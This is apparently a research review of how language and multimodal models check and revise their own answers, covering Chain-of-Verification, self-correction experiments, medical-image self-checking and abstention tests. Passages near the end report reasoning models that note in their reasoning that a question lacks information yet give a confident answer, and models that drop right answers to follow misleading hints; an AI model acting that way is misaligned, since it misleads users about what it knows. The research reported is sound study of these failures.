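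By default, GPT-3.5 picks out the objects in the draft, compares them with the descriptions and writes the revision. An object stays in the revision if at least one of the seven descriptions mentions it. When Xie and colleagues required at least three mentions, LLaVA-1.5 lost its entire accuracy gain because the method rejected too many real objects.

They tested R-CoV on 900 questions from POPE. Average accuracy rose from 87.0% to 91.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 86.2% to 88.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. The published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to work out where the gains came from:

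| Model | Present objects accepted, of 450 | Absent objects accepted, of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, plain | 420 | 87 |
| LLaVA-1.5, R-CoV | 395 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, plain | 330 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, R-CoV | 356 | 14 |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" less often, but it also got better at telling present from absent objects. Its sensitivity, *d′*, rose by about 0.5, compared with less than 0.2 for the verification prompt that Huang, Zhang and Yu tested. Qwen2.5-VL instead answered "yes" more often. Its net gain was only 16 correct answers, which a lower threshold for "yes" could explain.

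The gains were larger in free descriptions. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 52% to 30% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 42% to 30% for Qwen2.5-VL. F1 for the objects mentioned rose for both models, so the captions did not improve merely by naming fewer objects.

The researchers chose the method's best settings by comparing results on POPE with LLaVA-1.5, so its gain there may be somewhat overstated. Without GPT-3.5, its accuracy was 89.9%, about three points above the plain model. The method was also slow, and it needed around 13 seconds per question on a professional graphics card to beat the plain answer.

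Hiding information from the checker did not always help. When the model saw only the part of the picture inside the box, its accuracy fell to 83.9%, lower than the plain model's. A draft can mislead the checker, but the rest of a picture often helps it identify what is in the box.

### What the second pass knows

Huang's survey groups Chain-of-Verification with methods that revise the claims in a draft. The method needs only extra prompts but, like any self-check, it relies on the same learned knowledge that produced the draft. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace for a politician, asking about it separately will probably produce the same error, and the final answer will appear verified even though it is wrong.

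*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about engineering, where answers often depend on detailed and recent information. It combines the checks with retrieved documents. *Retrieving, Rethinking and Revising* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already combined verification with retrieval and reported better results than other retrieval methods. The results on the 2023 biographies also suggest that outside evidence matters most for obscure subjects. Llama 65B with factor and revise scored 71.4 overall, compared with 61.6 for PerplexityAI, a search-based system that did better on very rare facts.

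In Chen and colleagues' test, though, giving the model the passages at the start worked better on all four sets of requests than using them only to verify a draft. Checking afterwards may still be useful when nobody knows which passages are needed until the draft is written.

Even good evidence does not guarantee a good revision. Huang cites a comparison of two editing programs, EFEC and RARR, that were given the same drafts and retrieved passages. On one set of questions, the score for how well the evidence supported the text rose by 12.9 points with EFEC and 8.0 with RARR. But human judges found that EFEC fully preserved the draft's intended meaning in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

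## Asking for a second look after the model has answered

Chain-of-Verification gives the model a planned series of questions, but most people who doubt an answer simply ask the model to check it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested such requests on reasoning problems and found that accuracy never rose and usually fell. (This is a different team from the one that tested verification prompts on POPE.) Later experiments with more models found gains as well as losses. The effect depends largely on whether the model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

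### Revising without outside help

The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and described any problems, and then answered again with the review in its input. It could repeat the last two steps once. The researchers call this intrinsic self-correction because the model received no outside information.

The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to recall). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, while GPT-4 answered samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

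| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revision stopped once the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

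The last column shows why some earlier papers reported large gains. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched, so the model could correct wrong answers but had no chance to replace right answers with wrong ones.

If a model retries only the questions it got wrong, even random guessing raises its accuracy. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that picked a new option at random each time would correct half of its errors in two attempts. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors. Most of the gain could therefore have come from knowing which answers were wrong, and someone who already knows that has little need for the model.

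In the published GPT-3.5 examples, the request was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." This wording assumes there are problems, so it works like a deceptive question when the answer is right. In one example, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. When asked to find problems, it reported a mistake and produced a wrong answer.

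A loaded request can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 70B also did worse after a more neutral one, which told it to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 36.5% after two reviews. With the same request, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90%, but that is only three questions out of 200 and could be chance. So for the strongest models of 2023, there is better evidence that reviewing didn't help than that it did harm, though GPT-4's net loss of 13 questions out of 200 on GSM8K is probably real.

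Huang and colleagues also found two ways in which a second look can appear to work when the gain comes from something else. One is that the model gets extra attempts. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0% using nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Self-correction can also help because the feedback step adds instructions that the first prompt lacked. In one test, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-correction raised the share it used from 53% to 61%. The original request had not made clear that the model should use all of them, but the feedback step did. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the model used 82% of the concepts in its first answer, and self-correction then lowered the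 figure to 75%.

### Feedback from outside the model

The usual reply to these results is that self-correction works when the model gets outside feedback, and Huang and colleagues agree. If a model writes a program and a computer runs tests on it, a failed test shows that the program is wrong, and the error message often shows where. Search engines and calculators can provide similar feedback. Such feedback protects right answers from needless revision and gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the first answer.

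Knowing that an answer is wrong can be enough for a model to correct it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters solve maths, science and common-sense problems one reasoning step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model had to name the first faulty step. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. Accuracy rose by 20–40% when correct answers were used to decide which solutions to revise.

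The models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when they went back far enough to remove the first error. But as in the 2023 experiments with known answers, they had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Samanta and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the models corrected themselves or only benefited from well-placed new attempts.

The outside source can help without knowing the answer. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen2.5-VL models answer questions about pictures and used a different model, InternVL3, to judge the answers. A "yes" from the judge kept the answer, and a "no" made the Qwen model try again. This raised accuracy on all three tests, and larger judges generally helped more. A judge from another model family can also get a picture wrong, but it may not make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

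### Checking one's own answers about medical images

Checking an answer may be simpler than finding it, but often isn't when the answer is about a picture. Solving an equation can take many steps, while checking a solution only means substituting it back in. To check the claim that a scan shows a mass in the left lung, however, the model has to read the same scan again.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open multimodal models, three of them built for medicine, on five collections of questions about medical images. Each model first answered a question. In a new conversation, the same model then received the image, the question and the proposed answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. A text-only judge had checked the answers against reference answers, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 of its verdicts.

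On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. The published averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right ones, so acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. In a related experiment on the same tests, about 41% of the first answers were right. At these rates, an accepted answer would be right about 45% of the time, only slightly more often than an unchecked one.

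The checks were unreliable on all five tests. Jin and colleagues measure the checks by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A model that accepts every answer or rejects every answer scores 50%. The averages ranged from 52% on MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, to 60% on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images.

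The models differed more, with Phi-4-Multimodal accepting 46% of its wrong answers and HuatuoGPT-Vision 92%. The researchers sorted the questions into seven kinds, such as identifying anatomy, measuring and diagnosing, and found none on which self-checking was clearly reliable. In a smaller comparison, the rate at which five models accepted wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points lower for ordinary pictures than for medical ones, so the 71% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary pictures.

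Each model was also especially lenient towards its own errors. All six models judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told where the answers came from. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the lower ratio and 90% at the higher one.

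Hiding the proposed answer did not solve the problem. When the models answered the same question again without seeing their first answer, they gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it in 79% of cases. By a stricter count, they reached the right answer in only 8%. Hiding the draft had worked better in Chain-of-Verification, where the checking questions were easier than the original request, whereas here the models faced the same question about the same image.

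The models used the image, but not very selectively. When the researchers replaced it with the most similar other image, the models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 80% of the right ones. In some cases, the similar image may have shown the same finding.

### Turning a disagreement into a visual test

The proposed repair, MirageCheck, rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted. It uses the same model throughout, but each stage sees different information:

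1. Contrast: the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. It then compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them.
2. Measure: in a new conversation, the model sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It writes down what it observes.
3. Bind: the model sees this observation and both answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. If this isn't the original answer, the acceptance is withdrawn.

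Suppose the first answer places a mass in the left lung and the second places it in the right. The neutral question might be which side the mass is on. The second answer helps decide what to look for, but it doesn't count as a vote for the right lung.

| Test | Wrong answers accepted, plain check | With MirageCheck | Balanced accuracy, plain check | With MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 73.8% | 32.4% | 53.5% | 62.1% |
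| VQA-RAD | 73.6% | 42.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% |
| SLAKE | 68.2% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 63.5% |
| MedXpert-QA | 76.1% | 42.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| PMC-VQA | 72.9% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 65.3% |

MirageCheck made the models much less likely to accept wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right ones, down from over 80% to between 62% and 64%. On MedXpert-QA, the loss cancelled out the gain. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Accepted wrong answers fell from 73% to 40% when averaged by test, but from 71% to 45% when averaged by model. Both averages cover the same 30 combinations of model and test, so they should agree, and at least one of the tables they come from must contain errors.

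Jin and colleagues tested whether MirageCheck helps only by rejecting more answers. On PMC-VQA, withdrawing acceptances at random lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%, while MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%. They say they matched the number of withdrawals, but the published rates suggest that the random version withdrew far fewer. The conclusion that MirageCheck does more than reject extra answers still holds, because random withdrawals reduce the acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same proportion and so can't make the check better at telling them apart.

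MirageCheck needs about nine requests per question, and it does more to keep answers from getting worse than to improve them. In one experiment, the models received each verdict as feedback and revised their answers over five rounds. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with plain self-checking and ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck.

### How the wording of the check changes the result

Zhu and colleagues (not the team behind Cancer-Myth) also tested how much depends on the wording alone. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered questions and then checked its own answers. With five of the prompts, it gave a direct verdict of "yes" or "no". With the other three, it first wrote and answered one, two or three checking questions. A "yes" kept the answer, and a "no" led to a new attempt. The tests covered everyday pictures (VQA), school science (ScienceQA) and images of tables (TableVQA). These are the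 final accuracies in per cent:

| Check | VQA | ScienceQA | TableVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt 1 | 47.23 | 81.71 | 55.00 |
| Direct prompt 2 | 50.78 | 81.90 | 55.67 |
| Direct prompt 3 | 52.36 | 82.20 | 55.33 |
| Direct prompt 4 | 52.11 | 81.85 | 57.00 |
| Direct prompt 5 | 51.86 | 81.64 | 57.00 |
| One generated question | 51.72 | 81.36 | 53.66 |
| Two generated questions | 50.64 | 80.94 | 52.11 |
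| Three generated questions | 50.21 | 80.58 | 51.44 |

Changing only the wording of the direct prompt changed accuracy by five points on VQA, as much as some papers report for a new method, but by less than 0.6 points on ScienceQA. No prompt was best on all three tests, but prompt 4 was within 0.4 points of the best on each, so a user wouldn't lose much by picking it. The table has no row for unchecked answers, so it doesn't show which prompts were better than no check at all.

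Accuracy fell on every test as the model generated more questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions carry over the model's uncertainty, distract it from the original question and add new chances for error. A longer check may therefore not be a more careful one, although a larger model might write better questions.

Text-only models are just as sensitive to the wording of the request. Huang and colleagues tried three review requests on Llama 2, whose first answers scored 62.0% on GSM8K. After one review, the score fell to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on the request. The 58.0% score came from asking the model to verify its answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, that request did the most harm of the three, lowering accuracy from 64% to 24%.

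Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared five requests to revise on 11 models, using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The first answers were the same for every request. All five requests lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while more forceful requests to switch answers added more new errors than corrections.

Since no wording is safe everywhere, Zhu and colleagues propose combining several. Their method, MOTIVE, averages the probability of "yes" across the five direct prompts. If the average reaches a threshold, MOTIVE keeps the answer. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

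They prove a limit on how far the average can be off. If each check has an error with variance of at most σ², and the errors of any two checks have a correlation of at most ρ, the expected squared error of the average over *K* checks is at most

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*).

Averaging five checks with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) reduces the variance to 20% of a single check's. With a correlation of 0.8, it is still 84%. Checks of one answer by the same model probably share many errors, so averaging alone may achieve little. The proof also assumes that the checks are right on average, but the medical models' checks were not, because they accepted far too much. MOTIVE therefore also trains the model on answers labelled right or wrong, which goes well beyond changing the prompt. Zhu and colleagues report that it did better than other self-checking methods on five tests.

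### When to accept a revision

Zhang tested 29 open models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Revision sometimes helped a great deal, so the result from 2023 doesn't hold for every model and task.

Whether it helps depends on the starting accuracy as well as on the model's skill at revising. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

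(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*.

This is the break-even rule again, with wrong first answers in place of deceptive questions, so revision pays only when *a* < *f*/(*f* + *b*). A model that is usually right has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break. The table applies this limit to four of Zhang's results:

| Model and test | Starting accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Revision pays below | Change in points |
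|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but its accuracy fell overall because it changed more right answers to wrong ones and started from a higher accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain of the four models, even though it changed almost one in five of its right answers to wrong ones. If it had started at 90% accuracy and corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen by about 14 points.

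Llama-3.1-8B's starting score also looks suspiciously low, since the older Llama 2 70B scored 62% on GSM8K in the 2023 experiments. The first prompt may have kept Llama-3.1-8B from scoring as well as it could. If so, part of the gain would come from a better second prompt, as in the test with missing concepts.

Zhang compares three policies: always keeping the first answer, always taking the revised one, and using a separate program, called a gate, to decide whether to ask for a revision. The gate uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. The selective prompting on POPE similarly used an uncertainty score to decide when to add an instruction.

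The gate sometimes worked well. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% with revised ones and 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, however, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate scored only 0.6 points higher than always revising. A gate is therefore useful only if it beats both always keeping the first answer and always revising.

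Even when Zhang chose one of the three policies separately for each model and test, accuracy fell below that of the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records can't show for every case that the gate was tuned and tested on separate data.

Repeating the check does not remove the problem. Samanta and colleagues also ran their step-by-step method without access to the correct answers, so that the model itself had to decide which solutions needed correction. In later rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but left fewer of the right ones alone. The researchers then tried stricter and looser rules based on nine checks of the same answer:

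| Rule for revising an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds an error | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks does | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine do | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine do | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The last two columns have different bases, so we can't subtract one from the other. But by Zhang's formula, none of the four rules raises accuracy unless fewer than about 37% of the first answers are right, and above that level they all lower it. Nine checks by the same model mostly moved the balance between missed errors and false alarms, much as a cautious prompt did on POPE.

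How the loop ended was more informative. When it ended because the model accepted a solution, 2.5% of the initially right answers had become wrong and 6.4% of the initially wrong ones had become right. When the model judged a solution wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, 51% of the initially right answers ended up wrong. When the loop ran out of rounds, 77% did.

Samanta and colleagues therefore added a rule that returns the first answer unless the model ends by accepting a later one. With this rule, the method gained more than it lost and did better than Chain-of-Verification and another self-correction method for every model except the smallest Llama. The rule is simple, but the researchers designed it after seeing which endings did the most damage, so it still needs testing on fresh problems.

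### Changing an answer under pressure

People often give a model a hint when they ask it to look again. Dang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, measured how strongly hints affect answers about pictures. Twelve open multimodal models first answered multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from nine existing tests. The researchers then asked each question again with an added hint, such as "The true answer is" followed by a wrong option. On average, 65% of the initially correct answers became wrong.

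The hint was part of a new prompt, so the models had no earlier answer in the conversation to keep or change. Following a statement that claims to give the true answer is not absurd, and some of the models may have treated the hint as an instruction. But the picture contradicted the hint, and the models had shown they could answer correctly without it.

Subtler hints also worked. One hint said that blue buses are rare in cities, and a model then denied that the bus in the picture was blue. The researchers also chose a harder set of questions that had misled at least six of the twelve models. On these, indirect hints overturned 81% of right answers and direct ones 67%. Warning the models in the prompt about misleading content, or asking them to reason step by step, made little difference, and about 70% of the right answers still changed. The one-line warning in the Mount Sinai experiment worked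 much better, but that experiment used different models and a false detail about the patient rather than hints that named a false answer.

Dang and colleagues also tried hints that named the correct option, which turned 83% of the wrong answers into right ones. Together with the result for false hints, this suggests that the models usually gave whatever answer the hint named, rather than looking at the picture again and noticing their mistakes.

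A changed answer is therefore not in itself evidence that the model reconsidered. We need to know whether the model changes wrong answers more readily than right ones when it gets the same challenge. Suppose a model has 80 right and 20 wrong answers, and the user responds to each with "I don't think that's right." If the model drops half of each group, it gives up 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Of the 50 dropped answers, 80% were right, the same share as among all 100, so knowing which answers the model changed doesn't help us tell which were wrong. If it instead drops 16 wrong answers and 8 right ones, two-thirds of the dropped answers were wrong, and the model must have used some information about the question.

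As a control, researchers should therefore challenge right and wrong answers in the same words. If the challenge names an answer, they should vary which one it names, and sometimes suggest a different wrong answer when the model's first answer was wrong. A model that reconsiders should tend towards the correct answer whatever the hint, while one that merely complies will follow the hint whether it is right or wrong. Dang and colleagues report results for hints towards the correct answer when the model was wrong and away from it when the model was right. The models followed correct hints more often, which could mean that they checked the hints a little, or that they were less sure of the answers they had got wrong and so easier to move either way.

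Researchers also need to ask the question again with no hint, because some answers change by chance. Dang and colleagues took the questions on which models were most easily misled and had four models answer each one 20 times. For about half of these questions, the most common answer made up less than 62% of the responses, so a single changed answer on one of them means very little.

Jin and colleagues tested acceptance with a similar control. They took pairs of competing answers to the same medical question, one of which Phi-4-Multimodal had already accepted, and asked the model to judge each as the proposed answer. It accepted both answers in 187 of 255 pairs. Among the pairs with one "yes" and one "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68. The model would probably have confirmed whichever answer the user suggested.

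Resisting a hint doesn't prove that a model has reconsidered its answer either. Dang and colleagues trained the twelve open models on 2,000 examples with misleading hints and tested them on a separate set of questions about pictures. False hints now overturned only 7% of right answers, but true hints corrected only 16% of wrong ones. The models had apparently learned to ignore both kinds of hint, which protects them from mistaken users but also makes it harder for users who are right to correct them.

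## Models that reason before answering without being asked

Most of the instructions described so far ask a model to work through a question before it answers. Reasoning models do this anyway, because their developers have trained them to write out a chain of thought first, so asking them to think step by step adds less. Telling them what to do with a faulty question can still help, because they sometimes notice the fault while reasoning and then answer as if it weren't there.

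### How training differs from an instruction

Unlike an instruction, training changes a model's weights. Developers often make reasoning models through reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, describe a common version. The model writes several solutions to the same maths problem, and each solution earns a reward *r*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

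*A* = (*r* − μ)/σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two successful attempts. If checking intermediate results tends to lead to right answers, the model checks more often without being told to.

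The formula also suggests that, as a side effect, this kind of training favours guessing unless developers add a separate reward for admitting uncertainty. Suppose the model can't solve a problem but guesses correctly once in eight attempts. The correct guess has an advantage of +2.65, while "I don't know" has −0.38, the same as a wrong answer.

Ordinary models don't always follow an instruction to reason, and reasoning doesn't always help when they do. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added "Let's think step-by-step" to questions for GPT-4. Sometimes the model wrote no reasoning, or gave its score before its reasons. A stricter instruction made it give reasons first, but agreement between its scores and people's judgements was then 0.15 lower than without such an instruction, possibly because social judgements offer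 little to work out in steps.

Reasoning models can also be hard to instruct about the reasoning itself. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) considered having them mark each place where they were about to recheck a result, but found that they often didn't follow instructions inside their reasoning. If this is generally true, a request to verify every object may affect the final answer more than the reasoning before it.

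### Longer reasoning and visual errors

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight multimodal reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the non-reasoning model that other teams had built them from. On five tests of visual perception, all eight did worse than the original, at both three and seven billion parameters. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four, while the original counted correctly.

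The researchers also varied how long five of the models reasoned. They cut the reasoning off after a set number of tokens, or let the model stop and then added the word "Wait" so that it continued. Their third method changed the model's internal state *S* in each layer:

*S*′ = *S* + α*d*

The direction *d* is the average state during long reasoning minus the average state during short reasoning. A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative α shortens it.

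Accuracy usually rose at first and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. Maths questions benefited from longer reasoning, while questions about what a picture shows did best with short or moderate reasoning, though the chart for the picture questions stopped at 300 tokens, roughly a long paragraph or two. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy on both kinds of question, so making a reasoning model skip its reasoning is a poor remedy.

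The third method could also cause a rise and fall by itself. The model runs normally when α is zero, and a large change in either direction might disrupt it however long it reasons. But Liu, Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern with the other two methods, which don't alter the model's internal state. The "Wait" method is particularly relevant to prompting because it works like a second look inside the reasoning.

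For a combined test, the researchers collected 500 questions about perception and 500 that required reasoning, mostly in maths and science. These are the results for the larger models, in order of how much they wrote on the perception questions:

| Model | Training | Tokens per perception question | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | Reinforcement only | 90 | 62.3% | 51.8% |
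| ThinkLite-VL | Reinforcement only | 110 | 63.3% | 50.4% |
| MM-Eureka | Reinforcement only | 140 | 62.0% | 54.0% |
| MM-R1 | Reinforcement only | 140 | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| R1-OneVision | Worked examples, then reinforcement | 163 | 55.7% | 44.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | Worked examples, then reinforcement | 188 | 59.2% | 48.9% |

The two models that wrote the most had the lowest perception accuracy. They were also the only two that had first been trained to imitate worked examples, so the table can't separate the effect of length from that of training. Both also had the lowest scores on the reasoning questions, where longer reasoning should help, so they may be weaker models overall. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so most of the differences among the other four models could be chance.

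Liu, Xu and colleagues offer measurements of attention as an explanation for the errors. The reasoning model they examined gave less attention to the image than its non-reasoning counterpart, especially in the later layers, and more to the instruction. Longer reasoning reduced attention to the image further. When they asked whether a picture contained a grey wall, the model answered correctly after reasoning of normal length but incorrectly after they lengthened the reasoning.

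This fits the idea that long reasoning makes a model rely on its own text and on prior knowledge. But as with the verification prompt on POPE, less attention to the image doesn't necessarily cause more errors. A better test would be to restore the lost attention and see whether the errors go away.

The evidence that accuracy falls is stronger than the evidence for why it falls. Wang and colleagues' results on PVFH-Bench suggest that accuracy also falls in newer models.

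### When reasoning training improves answers about pictures

In contrast, *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) found that reasoning models did better. The researchers added irrelevant images or text to school science questions, many of which included pictures. One question asks whether an object is scratchy or shiny, and the distraction is a sentence claiming that the Earth is flat.

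They tested MM-Eureka, one of the models in the table above, along with another reasoning model called VL-Rethinker. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without and then with the distraction:

| Distraction | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-Rethinker-7B | MM-Eureka-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated picture added | 85.2 → 82.9 | 87.7 → 88.0 | 89.2 → 88.1 |
| Unrelated picture placed beside the real one | 78.2 → 84.8 | 82.8 → 88.9 | 81.9 → 88.5 |
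| Irrelevant hint added | 85.9 → 79.0 | 88.1 → 82.3 | 87.0 → 80.4 |
| Irrelevant text placed in a useful hint | 87.2 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 89.1 | 90.2 → 88.5 |

The two reasoning models beat Qwen2.5-VL in every comparison, by one to five points. This is consistent with the perception results, because science questions also require knowledge and inference. Reasoning training could easily make MM-Eureka better at working out which property fits an object and worse at noticing small details in a photograph. The training may also have included problems similar to those in this test.

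However, reasoning gave little protection against misleading text. An irrelevant hint lowered the scores of the two reasoning models by about six and seven points, compared with seven for Qwen2.5-VL. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini lost only 0.4 points, so this weakness isn't inevitable. Oddly, an extra picture raised all three scores in the second row of the table by more than six points. The paper doesn't explain why, and the questions with and without the extra picture may differ in some other way.

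Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested an instruction to ignore irrelevant information on several ordinary models. Without the instruction, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B scored 63.3% whether or not an unrelated picture was added. With the picture, the instruction raised its score to 73.8%, so it must have helped in some way other than countering the distraction, perhaps by making the expected form of the answer clearer. On the same questions, the instruction lowered the larger Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 83.1% to 81.4%.

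### Questions that have no answer

A model should decline to answer some questions. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, the model should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 collections. Some lack essential information, some have a false premise, and others concern future events or matters of opinion. A model passes if it says it doesn't know, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question. The test also includes answerable questions.

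Two of the reasoning models have ordinary counterparts from which their developers built them:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training raised the models' accuracy on answerable questions by three and five percentage points, but it lowered the rate at which they declined unanswerable ones by 20 and 28 points. The paper gives the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. In relative terms, the models lost about a third of their correct refusals.

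The reasoning models did worse even in maths and science, the subjects where reasoning helps most. Kirichenko and colleagues made maths problems unanswerable by removing everything before the final question. In one, the task is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is three metres above the ground. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried several lengths, worked backwards from the four answer options, and gave one of those options as its final answer.

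More generally, the reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem has no solution but still leave this out of their answers. Qwen3.5-Plus did the same with the missing licence plate in PVFH-Bench.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers are responsible, as the advantage formula would suggest, but their results only partly support this. They also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on gradable problems lowered the share of unanswerable questions that Tülu 3 declined from 53% to 51% in the small version and from 67% to 66% in the large one. These drops are far smaller than 20 or 28 points. The DeepSeek model was also trained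 to imitate examples from a larger reasoning model, which may have taught it to always answer.

The test's set-up probably contributed too. The researchers limited the reasoning to at most 4,000 tokens, and for s1.1 they then added the words "Final Answer:", which prompts the model to give a definite answer. The small language model that graded the responses agreed with people only 88% of the time, but grading errors alone could hardly explain such large gaps.

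More reasoning had mixed effects. With a larger token budget, s1.1 got more answerable questions right but declined unanswerable ones no more often, and on some tests less often. OpenAI's o1 declined 66% of unanswerable questions overall, the same share as Llama 3.3. On science questions, it declined 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two sets of maths questions, changing the reasoning effort shifted the rate by at most three percentage points.

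### What a system prompt could repair

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt with instructions on when not to answer. If there is too little evidence, the model should say "I don't know" rather than guess. If a question is nonsensical, leaves out essential information or makes a false assumption, the model should ask for clarification. It should pick an option in a multiple-choice question only if the question gives enough information.

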